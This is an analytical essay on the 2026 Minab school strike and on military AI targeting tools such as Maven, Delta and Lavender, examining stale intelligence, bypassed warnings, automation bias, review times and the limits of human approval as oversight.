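CENTCOM officers created the coordinates for the strike from outdated data provided by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), people briefed on the investigation told The New York Times (2026). The school building had once been part of the base, and satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance, according to a CNN report of 7 July summarised in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026). The DIA's entry was probably accurate when written, but it stayed the same for at least nine years after the fence went up.

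One analyst noticed as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have turned from a naval facility into a school, according to press accounts of the investigation that 25 senators cite in a letter of 13 July (U.S. Senate, 2026). The analyst's remark went into a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the authoritative targeting database. The Decoder, drawing on the *Los Angeles Times*, describes the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures that investigators found.

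The analyst had apparently recognised from overhead images that the building had become a school, but the database still listed it as a "naval facility". Recognising the change was the hard part. In Rasmussen's terms, a fence and a gate are physical form, while "school" is a purpose, and software that compared images might have found the fence without inferring the new purpose.

The senators write that staff reviewed the site several more times in later years without correcting the entry. In a separate letter, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) says that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". The reviewers' method is not public. If they checked the entry only against other records in the database, they would have found it consistent each time.

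Repeated review can make an old entry look more reliable than it is. Suppose a record is based on a 2013 image and an officer confirms it in 2024 without seeing a newer one. A screen that shows "last reviewed 2024" is accurate, but it leads the reader to think the evidence is 11 years newer than it is. The reader needs the date of the newest observation. It is unknown whether the Minab record displayed either date.

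Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, gave a different account in May, saying that the school was on an active cruise missile site, according to The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief*. The neighbouring base could have been such a site without the school building being a military target, and his account doesn't explain why the data still listed the two as one facility.

### The warnings that arrived

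The 2019 remark never reached the people who approved the strike, but according to CNN's sources another warning did. Three of them said that senior military officials received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, and Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* also describes them as automated. Two sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for the sake of "expediency", because they didn't want to delay the target lists at the start of the war.

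| Detail | Where it was | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| A fence and a separate entrance | Satellite images, by 2016 | Did not reach the targeting database |
| The site looked like a school | An analyst's remark in another tool, 2019 | Did not reach the targeting database |
| The intelligence was old and needed checking | Alerts in the targeting platform, 2026 | Reached senior commanders, who bypassed it |
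| Likely harm to civilians at the site | Nowhere, because specialists did not assess it | Nobody gathered it |

The first two rows are display problems in the broad sense, because a link between the two systems could have shown the word "school" to the person choosing the target. The third row is not a display problem, because if CNN's sources are right, the system did what its designers intended and the people in charge went ahead.

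The commanders overrode a general warning about the age of the intelligence. Nobody had told them that the building was a school. Such a warning is less persuasive when it appears beside much of the list, and Adil Haque, a law professor whom Reed quotes, noted that the intelligence on many targets was more than ten years old. In the earlier example of 100 proposed targets, the age of the imagery separated the reliable targets from the doubtful ones. If the intelligence behind most of a list is old, its age no longer helps a commander choose among the targets, but it becomes a strong reason to distrust the whole list.

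Re-checking might not have taken long. If 500 entries carried the warning and each needed two hours of an analyst's time, 50 analysts working ten hours a day could have finished in two days. The real numbers are not public, but the senators point out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. Commanders could also have struck the unflagged targets first. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

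Fewer people were available to object than a few years earlier. A 2022 Pentagon strategy called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, but the Trump administration ended that programme in 2025, according to Hannah Allam's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026). Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. Sharon Zhang's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (2026) reports that CENTCOM's civilian harm team shrank from ten people to one. Bloomberg's sources said that such specialists never assessed the school site, which Bloomberg connected with the cuts. If nobody did that assessment, even a well-designed display would have had no information about civilian risk to show.

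### The dispute over AI

Many people immediately blamed AI for the school strike. Patricia Brennan, a U.S. Air Force officer, writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and used the Maven Smart System to identify and rank targets. Anthropic's language model Claude was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. When reporters asked in March whether AI had played a role in the school strike, CENTCOM declined to comment (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

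Within three weeks, former military officials and others familiar with the operation had told the news site Semafor that human intelligence failures, not AI, were responsible and that people had overlooked clear signs of a school, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026). Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* calls the early speculation about AI wrong, but also warns that automation increases the number of strikes a force can carry out and so could produce deadly errors on a large scale.

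A Bloomberg investigation in October attributed a larger role to Maven, citing people involved in the internal review, according to a summary by EconoTimes. Military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven then recommended it, among other sites, for attack on the first day. The people cited said that some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much and that the system cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, said on 23 October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment.

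These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The wrong entry was older than Maven's use in this war, so AI did not create it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes roughly this position, arguing that AI can amplify existing failures and change the conditions in which people exercise judgement.

One way to amplify an error is to count the same evidence twice. An officer sees a database entry that describes a naval facility and a recommendation to attack it, and may take the recommendation as a second opinion. If the software's only evidence about the building was that entry, the recommendation was just as likely whether the building was a base or a school:

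P(recommended | entry says base, building is a base) = P(recommended | entry says base, building is a school)

In that case the recommendation is no evidence of what the building is, and it shouldn't change how sure the officer is. It would be evidence only if the software had also examined something independent, such as a recent image. An officer can't tell whether it did unless the display shows what each recommendation is based on.

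Speed can also let errors through. When a staff draws up a target list in minutes instead of hours, there is little time for someone to remember a detail such as a fence, unless commanders deliberately spend the time saved on checking. The reports don't show that this happened with the school. They do suggest that CENTCOM could propose targets faster than analysts could refresh the intelligence about them, and its commanders were responsible for closing that gap.

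### The inquiry and the changes to Maven

The investigating officer, a general from outside CENTCOM, submitted a report in April. Cohen wrote in July that CENTCOM had held it since then and had given only a handful of officers access to the interviews. Analysts had finished the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week of the strike. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. That stage had not begun by early July because nobody had ordered it, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike.

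A U.S. official gave Cohen another explanation, that the independent investigation was supposed to replace the third stage because agencies with a role in the strike should not be examining it. The official attributed the delay since April to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. That would justify a long inquiry, but it doesn't explain why commanders who were still launching strikes couldn't see the interviews.

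The Associated Press (2026) found that there was still no final accounting more than 120 days after the strike. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to delay publishing the findings until after the November midterm elections. The Pentagon had not announced a release date by 23 October, and it appears not to have published the findings by early December.

Since then, the military has made dozens of changes to its Maven software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report from September. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian or military use. CENTCOM has also added more publicly available information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets. But Maven still can't correct the authoritative databases.

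These changes deal mainly with missing detail. A flag that reads "this site may be a school" would be far better than one that reads "this entry is old", because it gives a commander a specific reason to stop. But someone who is prepared to bypass warnings in a hurry can bypass the new ones too. The software could make that harder by keeping a flagged site off the strike list until a named officer had recorded a reason. The reports do not mention such a rule.

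### What accidents can and cannot show

Accident investigations are a good way to establish how errors happen. One set of tapes is enough to prove, more convincingly than any experiment with students could, that a trained crew can report a climbing aircraft as descending while their consoles show the correct altitude. The strength of the evidence from each case depends on its records, so the account of Minab will remain provisional until the Pentagon publishes its findings or someone else obtains them.

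Accidents reveal almost nothing about how often such errors occur. The Defense Science Board observed that with so many Patriot units and aircraft in the same area, there were millions of opportunities for a friendly-fire accident, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen. Nobody knows how often a crew saw a false missile symbol and held fire. If an outdated entry leads to a strike on an empty warehouse, there may never be an inquiry, and then nobody will count the error.

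A single accident is also weak evidence that one system is worse than another. Suppose one targeting process makes a disastrous error with 1 target in 1,000 and another with 2 in 1,000, and that errors are independent. Over 1,000 targets, the first has a 63 per cent chance of at least one disastrous error and the second has an 86 per cent chance. Although the second process is twice as dangerous, someone who knew only that such an error had occurred could hardly tell which process the staff had used.

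An inquiry also cannot establish that a different display would have prevented the deaths. Investigators can easily pick out the arrow, the no-strike list or the 2019 remark because they know which of several thousand facts turned out to matter. Rogers might have fired even if he had known the aircraft was climbing, since it didn't answer his warnings. The Kunduz crew had the right coordinates and did not use them. An officer at CENTCOM who saw the word "school" would very probably have stopped, but that is a guess about people who, according to CNN's sources, had already bypassed one warning.

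Researchers can test such guesses by replaying an accident. They could give naval crews the recorded radar data from 1988, show an altitude arrow to half of the crews, and count how many in each group fire. The crews would have to be unfamiliar with the case, and they would still know that no real aircraft was approaching.

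## What is known of systems in military use

Good descriptions now exist of what Maven, the main American system, does, but the public can't see the screens on which officers planned the strikes on Iran. The fullest description is CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which draws on video demonstrations, a recent book by the journalist Katrina Manson, and unpublished documents from Palantir, the system's main software contractor. Much of the information therefore comes from people who sell Maven or chose to buy it.

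### One map instead of eight or nine systems

Before Maven, an officer planning a strike might have consulted radar, drone video and intercepted signals on separate systems, sometimes using printouts from terminals in different places. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff had moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) gives the September count as "six, eight, ten". Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the programme, estimates that analysts spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

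Maven shows data from many sources on one map. U.S. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition software finds possible targets in live video and draws a yellow box around each one. The user can check the software's label, select the target and see a ranked list of aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user can compare these by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack, and watch the result on the same screen.

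Those comparisons help the user choose a weapon. They don't help with the earlier step of judging whether the object in the box is a military target, which depends on the age and source of the evidence. CSIS writes that Maven also shows friendly forces and civilian populations, and that users can easily switch between types of sensor. CSIS doesn't mention a confidence score beside the yellow box or a date on the evidence, though the software may well have both.

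*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) found that Maven can also restrict data and change the interface according to a person's role or security clearance, which makes it easier to share a map with allies. But clearance is a poor guide to what someone needs to know. An allied officer might have the authority to approve a strike but not the clearance to see the image it is based on. If the screen gave no sign that the image existed, the officer wouldn't know to ask a colleague to look at it.

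Soldiers design some of the displays themselves. The U.S. Army's *TF Cardinal Innovates with Maven* describes a project led by a flight operations sergeant, Brandyn Brooks, to connect an aviation planning program to Maven. Brooks said that one of the hardest problems for developers was to "convey the right information in the simplest way possible". The Army is preparing a course for people who want to build such tools with little or no code (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*). A sergeant may therefore decide how much detail pilots in the same battalion see. That sergeant probably knows the pilots' job better than a contractor would, but may not know about automation bias.

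### Where language models come in

Palantir's documents describe several Maven tools that use large language models. Maven Threads analyses documents that a user uploads. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that draw on an organisation's information, and Maven Logic lets users build functions that rely on a language model. Sean Batir, a former technology chief of the programme, told Manson that language models can also search thousands of detections for patterns over time and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions.

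Interpreting intentions is the riskiest of these uses. Intentions are at the top of Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy, and no sensor can confirm them, so the analyst needs to see which detections the model relied on. CSIS does not describe any links from the models' answers to their sources.

An anonymous official told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. If the two gains multiply, targeting is 50 times faster. CSIS gives no measurements to support either number. It also writes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing "analytical rigor or judgment quality" because people can check the software's labels, but this doesn't show that people check them well.

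The model behind these tools may also change. The first was Anthropic's Claude, but in 2026 the Pentagon told its contractors to stop using it after a dispute over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. When CSIS wrote its account, it was unclear which company's model would replace Claude. A new model may leave out different exceptions and doubts from the same reports, so staff who had learned what the old model tends to omit would have to learn this again for the new one.

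### More than 100,000 users

A Pentagon official told Harper (2026) that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps expanded its licences on 1 October, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that all Marine Corps commands can now use the system.

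NATO has its own version of the Maven Smart System on its own servers. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that it reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, which means that commanders may use it for real missions as well as exercises. SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* reports more than 10,000 users.

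Ash Lubecke, the NATO project's head of AI, told SIGNAL Media that if a country supplies an image but doesn't want the alliance to use it for targeting, staff can attach a tag that keeps it out of the targeting screens. Lubecke said that users "can't even make the mistake anymore". The tag prevents that mistake, but it could also hide a reason not to strike. If a tagged commercial satellite image showed a new playground beside a barracks, an officer choosing targets would not see the image. A notice that a restricted image of the site exists, with the name of someone who may open it, would reduce this risk.

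The NATO version of Maven is open to everyone in Allied Command Operations. But Colonel Arnel David, who directs the project, told Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* in November that many officers of similar rank would rather "stick with the PowerPoint", an attitude he considers dangerous. They may simply be conservative, or they may prefer slides because a named colleague wrote them and can answer questions. The published user numbers don't show how often people open Maven or which layers they look at.

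### The Marine Corps replaces written reports

The Marine Corps has gone furthest in changing how reports move up the chain of command. Units used to write situation reports in prose, and each headquarters combined the reports from below into its own. On 7 July 2026 the Corps switched to the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN), an application inside Maven. Marines now enter data in fixed fields, and AI combines the information on people, equipment and supplies in a dashboard for commanders. In its announcement, the U.S. Marine Corps (2026) says this will move it from being "data-rich but information-poor" to having "information superiority".

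Good evidence supports part of this plan. Hall's officers knew much more about their battalion when software added up the companies' figures for them. ODIN should also prevent copying errors, since it takes some of its data directly from official databases.

The danger is that the fields leave out important information. If a battalion has 48 trucks and 40 are running, a dashboard would show that 83 per cent are ready. A written report might add that 30 of the 40 have the same worn part and that no spares are due for a month. No standard field covers what Army doctrine calls exceptional information. ODIN may have a place for such remarks, but the announcement doesn't mention one.

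The U.S. Marine Corps order *Announcement of the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN)* (2026) keeps after-action reporting separate from ODIN, although Terrill (2026), in *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*, reports that ODIN will replace after-action reviews too. Under the order, active units must still send after-action reports to the training command within 30 days, and units in combat must send the history division a chronology by the 15th of the following month. Marines will therefore still explain events in prose, but some explanations will arrive weeks after a commander could have used them.

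The Corps says ODIN "dramatically reduces administrative workloads" but gives no figures. The Corps could test the tool with little effort by having some units send both kinds of report for a month, then counting the decisions that the prose would have changed.

### Delta in Ukraine

Ukraine's Delta is the best-known comparable system developed outside the United States. Ukraine's defence ministry describes it as a digital map that combines drone video, satellite images, sensor data and reports from people, and that troops can open on ordinary computers and mobile devices. A companion program, Vezha, shows live drone video.

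A front-line unit and its headquarters can therefore see much the same picture, so fewer people have to relay what someone else saw. A wrong mark on the map can also reach everyone at once. The ministry's public descriptions mainly cover what Delta can do, with little information on how often users open the video behind a mark or find that the mark is wrong.

### Twenty seconds a target

The most widely quoted figure for time per decision comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* published accounts by six Israeli intelligence officers of Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants during the first weeks of the war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person. According to the magazine, this was often only long enough to confirm that the person was male, although the officers knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

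The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The military may have been right about its rules and the officers about what happened in practice, since people under pressure can skip a required examination. No public record establishes how long the reviews took.

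If the officers' accounts are right, what reviewers checked mattered more than how long they took. Suppose 100 names include ten men whom the software has wrongly marked as militants. Checking that each person is male would remove none of them, whether it took 20 seconds or an hour. To find them, the reviewer would need to see why the software had marked each man and compare those reasons with other information.

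### Speed in exercises and war

American sources give several figures for speed. Probasco interviewed members of the 18th Airborne Corps, which helped develop Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. A targeting team of about 20 people matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 2024 an officer told C4ISRNet that passing on a target took less than a minute.

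Army leaders hoped that units would eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. At that rate, one person would have 3.6 seconds for each decision. Twenty people working separately would have 72 seconds each, which may be enough to dismiss an obvious false alarm but probably not to check the date of the latest photograph of a building.

Stanley said that during the war with Iran, Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every four minutes, day and night. This rate doesn't show how long anyone took to approve a target, because many people worked at once and staff had prepared some of the targets long before. The Pentagon could publish the review times, since software that handles the approvals could easily record them.

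Probasco also reports that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps switched off algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had fallen. Separately, they noticed that changes in the weather had made one algorithm worse, and worked with its developers to improve it. Operators can evidently recognise when software performs badly over many images, but a single wrong label from software that usually works is much harder to spot.

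### Air Force tests of AI planning

The U.S. Air Force has published more figures than anyone else, from a series of experiments called DASH that tested prototypes, not systems in use. In the second experiment, in July 2025, software recommended which weapon to use against a target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software took less than ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

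That is about 300 solutions for each problem, far more than a commander can read. The same release mentions an algorithm whose recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time before any correction. If that rate applied to the 300 solutions, about 90 would be invalid. Something would have to choose the few that the commander saw, and how well it chose would matter more than the other 290 or so plans.

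Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force in the project, gave a more cautious account than the release did. He said that the software took ten seconds to do what took a person 16 minutes, but that its plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that he expected people to have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

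The third experiment, in September 2025, went better. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the best software produced plans in under a minute and that 97 per cent of them were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their plans were viable. This difference counts against the assumption that a plan is safer because a person wrote it. But the comparison is between the best of several tools and typical human performance, and Henley doesn't say how many plans the judges assessed or how they decided which were viable.

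The organisers saw no hallucinations (made-up outputs). Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts this with other recent Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. Operators need help to find errors of that kind.

| Figure | What it measures | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper) | Targets struck | Wrong targets, and time spent reviewing each |
| 20 people matching 2,000 (Probasco) | A targeting team's performance in exercises | Each team's errors |
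| Ten seconds against 16 minutes (Air & Space Forces Magazine) | Time to produce a plan | Time to check it |
| 97 per cent viable against 48 (Henley) | Quality of the best tool's plans and of people's | How many bad plans people accepted |

The last gap could be the easiest to fill. Researchers from the Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on performance, workload and teamwork in the second experiment, but the official release omits the workload results. In a future experiment, researchers could plant some of the unviable plans among the good ones, as they did with bad detours in the RoboLeader studies.

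### Testers and auditors

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the Pentagon's independent office for testing major systems under realistic conditions. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that measuring usability, workload, fatigue and frustration is "more critical than ever" as the military adopts AI, and that surveys are often the only way to do it. That is true of frustration, but testers can measure operators' understanding directly, as Hall did.

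The report's lists of department-wide and Army programmes do not include Maven, although the Army's list includes the Command Post Computing Environment, an older system whose tasks Maven automates. This may be because the report covers the year to September 2025, and the Pentagon only decided to make Maven a formal programme in March 2026.

DOT&E may struggle to catch up. According to Legis1, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in June 2026 that DOT&E had 173 programmes to oversee and a depleted workforce. GAO has also recommended that the Pentagon's testing policy require continuing input from a system's users. For displays, that input would be most useful if it covered what users misunderstood as well as what they disliked.

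### What officers want from AI advice

There is little survey evidence on how officers would like AI to present its advice. Paul Lushenko, a U.S. Army officer and researcher, surveyed officers at American war colleges in 2023 and described a "trust paradox", in which officers could support the adoption of AI-enabled weapons without trusting them. The survey was about weapons and oversight, so designers can't use it to decide whether to show a confidence score or a link to a source.

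Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen began the third Air Force experiment as a sceptic, but came to value the software's plans as a starting point and called some of them "80% solutions". Someone who regards a plan as 80 per cent finished expects to correct it, which is a healthy attitude. This suggests that the display should help users find what needs correcting, for example by marking the software's least certain assumptions.

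Such comments help identify problems, but the RoboLeader ratings show that people may prefer a display that is not the most effective.

### What the rules require

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, contains the most specific American rules for displays. Its 2023 version requires the interface of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be easy for trained operators to understand, give them feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

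These clauses don't cover software that only recommends a target. Even for a weapon such as Patriot, they don't rule out the error that killed the Tornado crew, because a symbol can be easy to understand and still be wrong. A rule for decision-support software would need to require it to show at least the age and source of the evidence.

The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy focuses on adopting AI quickly. It calls for an "AI-first" force that redesigns its procedures around what AI can now do, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The redesign could be a chance to build in better checks, because a staff that only adds AI to its old routine may keep a review step that nobody has time for anymore.

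CSET has addressed commanders directly. In 2025 it recommended that they:

- decide when, where and for what purpose staff may use a system
- train operators, and test those involved in lethal operations before they qualify
- certify units regularly
- appoint an officer responsible for the safe use of AI
- record the software's flaws and users' mistakes

The Army's plan for Maven partly meets the second recommendation with a standard eight-hour course. The course is several times longer than the training in most of the experiments on AI advisers, and should be enough for operators to learn the controls. It is probably too short for them to learn when the software fails, which requires examples of failure. The last recommendation would help supply those examples. If units recorded each wrong label or summary, along with what the operator had seen and opened, the Pentagon would soon have the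 data that researchers lack.

### The approval button

On 16 September 2026 a human rights commission of the U.S. House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Oliverio reports that Mysyshyn doubted whether a person supervising several AI systems could recognise a bad recommendation in time to stop it. Mysyshyn said that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the software.

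These conditions can fail separately. Showing the source of a recommendation doesn't help a staff officer who has 30 more waiting, and slowing the queue doesn't help if the screen shows only a score. Even with enough information and time, the officer may be unable to object if the commander expects every target on the list to go ahead.

Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the commission that policymakers should ask whether anyone can audit a system's decisions afterwards. Chapa said that small changes in the input can greatly change what statistical AI produces, and that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation. An audit would require the software to save what the operator saw at the moment of approval. A record of only who approved a recommendation, and when, would establish who was responsible but not whether that person had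 a fair chance of noticing an error.

### The case for faster displays

The military argues that systems like Maven improve accuracy as well as speed. A tired officer may mistype a digit when copying a coordinate from one system to another, and Probasco describes the manual process as full of opportunities for error. A shared map can also show an air defence crew where friendly aircraft are, which might have saved the Tornado. Speed can protect troops too, because a missile launcher that escapes while staff gather data can fire on them.

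This argument is sound where the software removes clerical work. If an analyst spends 97 per cent of a ten-hour day gathering data, as Cukor estimates, and Maven halves that work, the time available for analysis could rise from 18 minutes to more than five hours. The analyst could use that time to check the age of every image.

But the same analyst could use the saved time to process nearly twice as many targets, giving each one no more thought than before. The software permits either, and commanders choose between them when they set how many targets they expect each day. Officials have published the number of targets struck in Iran, but not how long analysts spent on each.
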